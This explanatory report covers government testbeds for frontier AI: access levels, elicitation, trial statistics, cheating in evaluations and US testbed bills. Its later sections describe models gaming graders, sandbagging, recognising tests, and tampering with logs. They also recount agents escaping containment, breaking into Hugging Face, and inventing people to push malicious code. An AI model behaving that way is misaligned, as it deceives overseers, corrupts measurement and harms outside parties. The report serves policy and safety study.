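# Government testbeds for frontier AI

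## What a government AI testbed is and what it is for

A government AI testbed is a facility or programme in which the state tests AI models itself. The case for one starts with the fact that AI developers know far more about their models than the officials who must decide whether and how to regulate them. A developer knows what data went into a model, what went wrong during training and how the model scored on internal tests. Officials mostly know what the developer chooses to publish. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists these "information asymmetries" among the main obstacles to sound AI policy. Outsiders cannot easily close the gap themselves. The leading companies have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, and a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so independent researchers cannot build a copy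 to study.

Officials know least about the models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that a regulator's authority over a model depends on facts such as the computing power used to train it, but the regulator cannot compel the developer to disclose those facts until it has established its authority. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments should preserve their ability to restrain AI development, describes a worst case in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knows it exists. Officials can use a testbed to learn what a model does once they have it, but to learn that it exists they need other tools, such as the reporting duties and whistleblower protections that *The Closing Window* recommends.

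### What counts as a testbed

The *TEST AI Act of 2025*, a bill that five U.S. senators introduced in May 2025, defines a testbed as a "facility or mechanism equipped for conducting rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of a technology's functionality, performance and security. Because the definition includes mechanisms, a testbed need not be a building. A team with secure computers, a set of test tasks and an arrangement for access to developers' models would qualify. Rigour and replicability distinguish a testbed from informal testing. The transparency requirement fits some government testing poorly, since results about weapons or hacking often stay secret.

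People often confuse testbeds with benchmarks, regulatory sandboxes, audits and licences. A benchmark is a standardised test with a fixed set of tasks and a score. A testbed may run dozens of benchmarks, along with work that no benchmark includes, such as having experts spend days trying to make a model misbehave. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator relaxes some rules for a limited time so that a company can try out a product under supervision. The company runs that experiment, whereas the government runs the experiments in a testbed and no rules have to be relaxed. An audit, as the term is used here, checks a model or a company against an existing standard. A licence is permission to sell. A regulator may require test results before granting one, but a testbed has no power to allow or forbid anything itself.

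The phrase "AI testbed" also has an unrelated use, for experimental computing hardware. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Illinois, has an "AI Testbed" of novel processors, which scientists test by running AI programs on them.

### The vocabulary of testing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes the model from the system, which adds a user interface, safety filters and a setting in which people use it. One model can be part of many systems with quite different risks, so testers have to decide whether they are testing the model or a system.

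An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations are sets of questions that software grades automatically. Others give the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice computer and retrieving a hidden string of text. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and look for weaknesses. Safeguards are measures that stop a model giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals and filters on its inputs and outputs. Evaluators often want safeguards switched off, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could have done. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, says in its 2026 *Incident Report* that it tests for hacking ability with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet.

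Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task. A model might pass a hard virology exam and still offer little uplift to someone who could find the same answers in a textbook. To measure uplift, researchers give some people the model and others only existing tools, such as internet search, and compare how they do. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, treats such studies as the standard for judging cheaper automated tests, but warns that they take too long to cover every danger.

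Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers rewrite prompts, supply tools such as a command line, let the model make several attempts and keep the best, or train it further on the task. According to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, these techniques can improve a model's performance about as much as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers did not try hard enough, and a determined criminal might get better results by trying harder.

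### One test from start to finish

A pre-deployment test evaluates a model before its developer releases it externally. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes ran such a test on OpenAI's o1. The model is weak by the standards of 2026, but the institutes' report describes the procedure in unusual detail (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

Much of the work happens before the model arrives. In *Early lessons*, AISI describes designing, reviewing and approving its experiments in advance, and even drafting reports with gaps for the results, because there is little time to design anything when a release is close. Once the testers had access to o1, they ran trial versions of their tests on a "development set", a group of practice tasks, and read through the results by hand for faults that might be holding the model back. They found that the early version of o1 had trouble calling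 tools and formatting its output. Staff adjusted the prompts, added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, and ran the full set of tests. They then returned to the practice tasks to fix the remaining problems and ran everything again. They wrote up the findings and shared initial results with OpenAI before the release.

For many of the tests, the institutes ran o1 as an agent, using software that let it act in a series of steps. At each step, the software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model returned a command, and the software ran it inside a sealed-off virtual computer and added the output to the next prompt. In the American hacking test, this continued until the model found the hidden text or had sent 100 messages.

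That test consisted of 40 public challenges, with ten attempts at each. o1 solved 45% of them at least once, while the best of the older models used for comparison solved 35%. o1's average on single attempts was 35%, so allowing ten attempts raised its score by ten points. Its lead over the older model was also ten points, or four tasks. By the institutes' formula, the standard error on a score of 45% is about eight points. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that figure implies because both models faced the same tasks, but it is still weak evidence of a real advance.

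The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. Private tasks serve as a held-out test, meaning that models cannot have trained on the questions because they are secret. Here o1 did no better than its rivals. It solved 79% of the tasks at the level of a technically minded non-expert, while the best comparison model solved 90%, and the two tied at 46% on tasks for a "cybersecurity apprentice". Two competent teams testing the same model at the same time therefore reached rather different conclusions about how it compared with others.

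US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that they had tested a version of the model that lacked some of the safeguards planned for release, over a short period, and had spent far less on computing than a human expert would have cost. They told readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release.

Testing has become harder since the o1 tests. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records that by July 2026 the institute was finding models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments, a behaviour known as sandbagging. The o1 testers mainly had to worry about a clumsy model, but testers now also have to ask whether the behaviour they see would carry over to real use.

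### How the idea developed

The idea that governments should do this work predates the concern with frontier models. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, of the AI developer Anthropic, wanted governments to measure AI systems repeatedly so that they would notice changes early. They had in mind facial recognition, deepfakes, biased software and recommendation algorithms, which companies had put on the market before governments found out about the harms. Their example was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, which in 2019 published tests of more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups.

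They also wanted governments to set the aims of the work and hold its datasets and tools, though contractors could help. Otherwise, they predicted, industry would fund measurement schemes that suited its own interests. A footnote says that governments would look at what is commercially available and would not seek more information than an ordinary customer could get.

A few months later, in January 2022, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a narrower plan. In *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, Tina Huang (2022) proposed that NIST test the AI that federal agencies buy to serve the public, such as software that identifies people eligible for benefits. Huang worried that AI systems can be brittle, meaning that they tend to fail when conditions change. For example, one AI tool for spotting collapsed lungs had been highly accurate at one clinical site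 but did worse at another, where the patients were different.

Under this plan, an agency would send NIST information on each model's purpose, designer and training data, and on the people it would affect. A mixed team of engineers, lawyers, economists and others would then choose tests case by case, because no single scheme could fit both a benefits screener and a chatbot for park visitors. The team would write a "report card" describing its methods and results, how the model might fail and how the agency should monitor it in use. Getting access to a model is fairly easy during procurement, since a company that wants the contract has a reason to cooperate. Huang leaves open whether a bad report card should stop the purchase.

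Attention turned to frontier models in 2023. That July, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) included a chapter on how government could monitor foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. In November, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England declared that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. AISI says its testing work began that month.

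The shift to general-purpose models changed testing in two ways. First, testers had to decide which dangers to look for, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test it against, as a benefits screener does. AISI began with the dangers it thought could do the most harm, including help with chemical and biological weapons and with hacking. Second, the aim was now to find dangers before release, so governments needed access to unreleased models rather than the customer access that Whittlestone and Clark had thought sufficient.

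### Four purposes, four designs

Governments want testbeds for at least four purposes, and a testbed built for one may serve another poorly.

Building reliable measures is the purpose on which the other three depend. Many existing benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to measure. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores hardly changed. A testbed for this kind of research should publish its tasks and methods and invite universities and companies to repeat its results. Its researchers can learn a good deal from models already on the market, or from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It needs good scientists and patience more than legal powers. The testbeds in the TEST AI Act would serve this purpose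 by helping to develop measurement standards for AI used by federal agencies.

Warning government of new dangers requires nearly the opposite approach. Missing a danger is the worse mistake here, so testers need the strongest elicitation they can manage and early access to the model. *The Closing Window* says governments should know before anyone builds a system able to automate AI research, let alone a directly catastrophic one. Testers also need to work quickly. In *Early lessons*, AISI describes a tiered system in which automated tests give a first reading within days. A worrying result leads to one or two weeks of manual testing, and a more serious one to several weeks of expert red-teaming, perhaps with an uplift study. A state tester can draw on secret intelligence about who might misuse a model and how, which is an advantage over private evaluators, but it also means that much of what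 the tester learns will reach only a few officials. Where no law compels access, the warning depends on developers' goodwill. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes a case from September 2026 in which AISI reportedly did not get access.

Legislators, by contrast, get more use from evidence about the whole field than from a verdict on one model. They need to know, for instance, how fast a dangerous ability is growing or whether safeguards hold up. In mid-2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Anyone considering restrictions on closed models would want to know how soon the same ability will be free to download. Such evidence requires running the same tests on many models,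 under the same conditions, over a long period. That is difficult to keep up, because AISI has also found that letting agents use more computing power changes how fast the frontier appears to move.

Evidence for rules also has to reach the people who write them. Whittlestone and Clark thought their proposal was most likely to fail by creating a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government", and they advised starting with small projects that a department had asked for. The UK government says in its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* that AISI's findings will inform policy decisions and feed into its dealings with companies and national security partners.

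Checking compliance is the most demanding purpose. A test that can keep a product off the market needs a threshold fixed in advance, a repeatable method, and records that can withstand a legal challenge from the company. The tester also needs a legal right to the model, since a company expecting to fail would not volunteer. Whittlestone and Clark argued that compliance checks must be continual because developers keep updating their systems after release. The science may not yet be good enough for this kind of testing. AISI wrote in 2024 that it was too immature for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, and the spread of cheating and sandbagging since then has not made certification easier.

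Using one testbed for several purposes saves money and scarce staff, but the purposes conflict. Publishing test tasks helps other scientists check them, but it also lets the next generation of models train on them. A developer that expects a private report and useful advice has reason to lend its engineers and explain how to get the best out of its model. If the same report could block a release, the developer has reason to give the testers as little help as the law allows.

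## What a regulator needs in order to test a frontier model

A regulator can miss a danger in a model if its testers receive the wrong version, run out of time or computing power, or don't know what a weapons designer would ask. These problems usually make a model look safer than it is, because testers who cannot get a model to do something will record that it didn't do it.

### Access

A regulator can test a model that is already on sale without any arrangement with the developer. But the developer's filters hide what the model could do without them, limits on requests keep samples small, and the public is already exposed to any danger the testers find.

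*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access before release. With black-box access, testers send the model inputs and read its outputs. Developers can also provide extras such as the model's written reasoning, copies saved at different points in training, and a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse. They may also let testers turn off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. Without these extras, the model's refusals may hide knowledge that a criminal could get by bypassing them.

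Even with generous black-box access, testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones they think of. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a particular trigger.

Grey-box access lets testers see or change some of what happens inside the model. They might see the probability it gives to each possible next word, so they can work out how likely an answer is without asking the same question hundreds of times. They might also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts leave hidden, which gives testers a better idea of the worst the model could do. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it.

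White-box access gives testers the whole model. They can observe and alter its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and look there for signs of deception or deliberate underperformance. On open-weight models, these methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed. As of January 2026, however, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model, so their value for the models that regulators worry about most is still extrapolated from open-weight results.

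Testers also need information about the model that they can't get by using it, such as what the developer left out of the training data and how the developer's own tests went. Developers often disclose very little of this. In one case, OpenAI assured the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but did not share those results.

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels. They designed these levels with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in mind. Developers who sign the code promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code is vague about what that means.

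| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, visible reasoning and filters that testers can switch off | Outline of training data, system prompt, assertions about internal tests, description of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Also tool settings and detailed accounts of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
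| AL3 | Also activations, full control of fine-tuning and direct access to the filters | Also a breakdown of training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

They think companies could offer AL2 today without much risk to their secrets. AL3 is harder to offer. It suits cases where the decision to release a model depends on the test, as it would for any regulator with the power to block a release. No outside tester appears to have had AL3 access. The levels are based on the public record, however, and companies may have given some testers more access than they announced.

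### Time and computing power

The EU code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less can usually run the tools they already have and catch obvious problems, but cannot design a new test or repeat one that failed. Testers who take longer may end up studying a version that nobody will use, because developers keep changing a model until its release.

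In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they had days for testing, down from weeks. Several testing groups often share a single connection to the model, and they reach its usage cap before they can finish a large evaluation.

A closed model usually runs on its developer's machines, so a government needs an agreed allowance of computing time on those machines as well as a budget. Buying its own computers is not enough. If the allowance or the budget runs short, testers have to stop agents early or allow fewer attempts, which lowers the scores for reasons unrelated to what the model can do.

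Good test tasks are also becoming expensive. Many models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of one benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. To build it responsibly, Canal would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A set of 20 tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a test. An AI company suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would have meant testing it on other people's systems.

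### Staff and secret knowledge

A regulator needs people who can get a model to perform at its best and interpret what it did, and money does not help much without them. AISI has spent years building such a staff and its own testing software. Some of the methods these people need are still unsettled. NIST published draft guidance on uplift studies only on 24 November 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft until 22 February.

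Testers also need expertise in the dangers they are testing for. A good software engineer cannot tell whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work, or which of two plausible answers would save a weapons programme a year. Companies can hire biologists, but governments keep much of the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons secret by law.

In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The NNSA also listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from a harmless one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's engineers see it without seeing the secrets behind it, and they used it to build a classifier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier had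 sorted conversations correctly about 96% of the time in preliminary tests. Most of the results of the NNSA's tests of the models themselves remain secret.

A policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* argues that secrecy makes mistakes harder to find in the classified tests that Executive Order 14409 set up in the United States, because no outside party has the expertise to catch them. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research centres to check the standards for the tests. Staff at such centres could hold security clearances, so the government would get a second opinion without publishing anything.

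### Secure premises

Criminals could use a stolen helpful-only model to commit crimes, or sell a list of ways around a developer's filters. Even word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design to someone who analyses enough of them. A developer that doubts a regulator's security therefore has a good reason to refuse deeper access, though it could also use security as an excuse.

Testers and developers can reduce these risks with methods other industries already use. Charnock and colleagues mention temporary accounts, logs of everything a visitor opens, and rooms where inspectors read documents under supervision. Testers can also use some white-box tools over a remote connection while the model stays on the developer's servers.

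Testing a model on the developer's servers protects the developer's secrets better than the government's. If a state tester sends classified questions to those servers, the company may be able to read them, and it could train its next model on any held-out test. The alternative is to put the model on government computers, which then become an attractive target for thieves. Engineers are working on secure enclaves, protected areas of hardware where each side can hide its material from the other, but existing ones require both sides to be online at once and are not yet efficient enough for very large computations.

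### Legal authority

Most testing before release still depends on the developer's consent. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to "stay on their good side" because the companies give access voluntarily. Chan thought this dependence led to the short deadlines, limited connections and expensive benchmarks. CAISSI, the US testing centre at NIST, is in a similar position. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the job of making "voluntary agreements" with developers and leading unclassified tests.

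A regulator without legal authority can test a model only as deeply and for as long as the company allows. The European Commission can demand access to a model that is on the EU market. Such a power also needs to cover a helpful-only version of the model and enough computing time to test it, because a company could otherwise comply with the law and still make a serious test impossible.

### How many trials are enough

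Suppose a regulator has all of this, and a model refuses all 300 of its testers' attempts to get dangerous help. The model might still give such help on other attempts, and the regulator needs to estimate how often.

Let *p* be the chance of a failure in any one trial. If the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one makes no difference to the next, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)^300. The higher *p* is, the less likely such a clean run becomes. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

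(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The failure rate is therefore probably below 1%. To get the bound down to 0.1%, the testers need *n* trials without a failure, where

0.999^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

If no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound ten times tighter takes about ten times as many trials. If one trial fails, testers need about 4,740 trials to support a bound of 0.1%. Even that bound may not be good enough, since a model that failed at that rate would give dangerous help a thousand times in a million requests.

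The calculation is sound if the 300 trials are independent, but that is doubtful. Testers rarely write 300 unrelated prompts. They might write 30 and word each one ten ways, and a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the next. If the correlation between wordings of the same prompt is 0.5, a standard correction for clustered samples divides 300 by 1 + (9 × 0.5). The 300 trials are then equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to more than 5%.

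Deliberate attackers are a worse problem because, instead of picking prompts at random, they look for one that works, then reuse it and share it. A model could refuse all 300 of the testers' prompts and still comply almost every time with another that they never tried. For judging this risk, the effort a skilled team needed to find its first successful attack is more informative than the failure rate over a sample of prompts. That measure may still understate the danger, since a better team might need less effort.

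### From a score to a judgement of danger

Evaluators cannot ask a model to carry out a real attack, so they give it substitute tasks. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators think of ways a model could cause harm, design "proxy tasks" that require similar abilities, try to get the model to do them, and act if it succeeds. If it fails, they usually conclude that it is not dangerous in that respect.

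That conclusion assumes that the evaluators thought of every important route to harm, that each proxy tests an ability a model must have before it can do the dangerous task, and that the evaluators tried hard enough to get the model to succeed. The second assumption is easy to get wrong. For example, an evaluator might suppose that stealing a company's files requires breaking its software, when a model could talk an employee into giving up a password.

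Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could sometimes justify these assumptions when the concern is human misuse. Evaluators can ask experts what criminals would do, and give themselves better access to the model than any criminal will have. But a model acting on its own might find ways to cause harm that no human has considered, and evaluators have no human attacker to compare it with. If the model also deliberately underperforms in tests, they cannot know how far the results fall below its real ability.

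Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers list the assumptions behind any claim that a model is safe, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. Development should stop where the risk is high and the justification is poor. They also say that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions for models acting autonomously, so the rule, taken literally, would halt work on any model for which the risk from autonomous action is high. Readers who find that unacceptable still have to address the underlying problem that a model's success at a dangerous task is much more reliable evidence of danger than its failure is of safety.

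### Models that cheat or recognise a test

Even a success can mislead, because models sometimes cheat. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the records of past tests at NIST's centre and found two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", a model finds the answer, for instance in a published walkthrough of a hacking challenge. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. Some models, asked to exploit a particular flaw in a server, instead flooded the server with traffic until it crashed.

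At least 0.3% of NIST's records on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and 4.8% on an internal hacking benchmark contained a success that came from cheating. Hamin and Edelman call these figures lower bounds, and later work suggests that the true rate can be far higher. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study from the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited each of 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but only 26.1% without cheating, so 37% of the passes came from cheating. Those passes made up about 15% of these runs. NIST's 0.3% is also a share of all runs, so Kouremetis's rate is some 50 times as high, although the two studies used different models and methods.

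The strictest instructions not to cheat cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some anti-cheating instructions. Some of the remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the computers that ran the test.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not very useful. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time, and often left them out of their written reasoning. AISI staff therefore read transcripts themselves before publishing scores, which slows the work. A regulator that ran 2,995 trials would need software to check most of the transcripts.

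The sources disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. NIST cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models tasks with no legitimate solution and found that more capable models generally cheated more. AISI saw no such pattern among the five models it compared, which tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI attributed the differences largely to how developers train their models. A newer benchmark seems to support AISI. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, though the models are of the same generation. Whichever view is right, a regulator that compares raw scores will penalise developers whose models follow the rules.

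A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it will look safer than it is, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars appeared cleaner than they were because their software cut emissions when it detected a test. Running more trials does not help, because they all share the same bias. White-box methods might help if testers can learn to detect from the model's activations when it recognises a test. Until they can, a regulator should treat good behaviour in a test as evidence of how the model behaves in tests, and give more weight to what it does in actual use.

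### Containment

To test whether a model can hack, testers have to tell it to attack something, often with the model's safeguards off. In July 2026, attacks from several such tests reached real targets.

The largest breach came from OpenAI's own evaluations. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models were supposed to have no internet connection, but they communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure to get online, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

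METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three investigators learned in a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), had shared an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, agents found a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, and also tried to tamper with the logs. This ruined the security of the test and also the measurement, because agents that share their discoveries are not independent trials, and investigators cannot fully rely on logs that the agents were trying to change.

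On 28 July, security staff at the AI Security Institute noticed data leaving a government test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents had acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It made up several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, and when someone challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. Another agent left instructions on a public site, and agents in later runs found and used them.

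AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and none of them had broken out of its sandbox. It had accepted the risk of internet access with weaker models and had not reconsidered it soon enough. Mistakes in some prompts also led agents to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI shut down the runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been active since 25 July and nobody had been monitoring the tests live.

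Anthropic's disclosed incidents had another cause. According to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left Anthropic's test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Between July and October, four leading developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or tests, about half of which reached outside parties.

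In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published advice on preventing and handling such events. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI, because a recent executive order requires the term. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls.

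Much of the advice applies directly to the summer's failures. Testers should let agents reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway. They should discard each computing environment after one use and block communication between agents except through intended channels. They should also assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Under these rules, AISI's agents could not have accessed the internet freely, and OpenAI's would have had more trouble setting up a message board.

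The agencies also advise on what to do after an incident, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. Operators should automatically stop the affected run and pause similar agents. Investigators should cross-check with models from a different family and have people check the key facts. Before restarting, they should confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, perhaps by replaying it. If the incident happened during training, they should take care that the repair does not teach the model to hide better.

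All ten practices are voluntary. The TechRadar article also objects that they are written for organisations that train and test agents, although none of the outside victims was doing either when it was hit. That objection is fair on the victims' behalf, but the intended audience includes government testbeds, which can accidentally attack outsiders as easily as companies can.

Tighter containment can make an agent look weaker than it is, because a human hacker can use the whole internet while the agent can reach only a short list of addresses. AISI plans to control network access in finer detail and to require a reason each time before granting it. Testers could also build larger imitations of the internet, but that would take more time and money, which they already lack.

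### When to test

The Hugging Face break-in is strong evidence that a model can do harm before the public can use it. The model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had not released, so a rule requiring a government test before release would not have applied to it. In a post quoted by Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, also concluded that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", since a misaligned model can do damage during training or internal tests. Most outside testing happens shortly before release, on the theory that harm begins once the public can use a model.

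A regulator could instead test at set points during training, and again before the developer's staff start using the model for their own work. Barnett and Thiergart explain that early testers look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and that the gap between the two must be long enough for them to notice the warning and stop. Nobody can yet predict the size of that gap, or guarantee that there will be one. The less a regulator knows about the gap, the more often it has to test, and testing for 20 business days at every checkpoint would badly slow a training run. It would be more practical to use a tiered system like AISI's and run only the quick automated tests at every checkpoint.

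Early testing also makes legal authority more important, because a regulator may not learn of a training run or an internal model unless developers are legally required to report it. The October practices recommend that developers assess the risks before starting a training run and continue only when their own leaders are satisfied. They also encourage developers to tell CAISSI and the NSA about incidents and near misses. Under these practices, a government would usually hear about a dangerous internal model only after something had gone wrong, and only if the developer was willing to report it.

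## Two bills in the US Congress that would create testbeds

Two bills before the US Senate would write government AI testing into law, but Congress has passed neither. The TEST AI Act (S. 1633), from May 2025, would have NIST and the Department of Energy build testbeds to work out how to measure the AI systems that federal agencies use, and would put no duties on AI companies. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938) that September. It would require developers of the largest models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over the models themselves on request.

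| | TEST AI Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | NIST, with the Energy Department | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible |
| Which systems | AI that federal agencies use | Systems above 10^26 training operations |
| Access | No special powers | Code, training data, weights and technical details |
| Who sees the results | Reviewers from government, industry and universities; Congress | The developer and Congress, with much of the testing classified |
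| What follows | Measurement standards and advice to Congress | Advice to Congress on permanent oversight |
| Duration | No end date | Seven years unless Congress renews it |

The Energy Department appears in both bills because it runs the national laboratories, which have supercomputers and many staff with security clearances. The nuclear agency that tested Claude is part of the department. According to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Luján Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Improve AI Testing* (2025), four of the TEST AI Act's five sponsors lead the Senate National Labs Caucus. Each of the four represents a state with at least one of the laboratories.

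### Earlier plans for federal testbeds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, contained early versions of both designs. It told NIST to work with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to help make testbeds available for developing safe AI. It also gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan its own testbeds, which it was to build as far as its budget allowed. These had to cover nuclear, chemical and biological threats and dangers to critical infrastructure, including those from abilities that models did not yet have but might soon acquire. Separately, the order required companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations to report the results of their own safety tests to the government.

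Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). A later president could not repeal a testbed law without Congress, which is a good reason to pass one.

Senators introduced the first TEST AI Act on the day Biden signed the order. The *TEST AI Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023) would have rewritten a subsection of the law that governs NIST. According to its official title, the version that later came out of committee was meant to improve an existing requirement for NIST to establish testbeds (U.S. Senate, 2023), so the agency already had a legal basis for such work. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 17 December 2024 (The Lobby News, *TEST AI Act of 2024*), little over two weeks before the Congress ended. It stalled without a floor vote, CDO Magazine (2025) reported when the sponsors tried again. John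 Thune, one of the original sponsors, has since become Senate majority leader, but he did not sponsor the new version.

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan also calls for testbeds, but mostly ones where researchers can pilot AI systems in realistic conditions and bring them to market. It proposes that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation invest in these testbeds in fields such as farming, transport and health care. They would help developers improve their products, but officials might learn little from them about the dangers of a frontier model.

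The plan covers measurement separately and calls for NIST to publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations of AI systems. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists that task as part of the agency's work. NIST can therefore do some of the work described in the TEST AI Act without a new law.

### The TEST AI Act's timetable

The TEST AI Act would start with a memorandum between the Energy Department and the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, to give NIST access to Energy's staff and facilities. The departments would have 180 days after enactment to sign it. Commerce would then have 90 days to appoint a working group of at most ten people from government, companies and universities, and the group would have a year to write a strategy. If every step takes its full time, the strategy arrives after

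180 + 90 + 365 = 635 days,

or about 21 months. NIST must have testbeds ready within two years of enactment and must build them in accordance with the strategy, which leaves 95 days.

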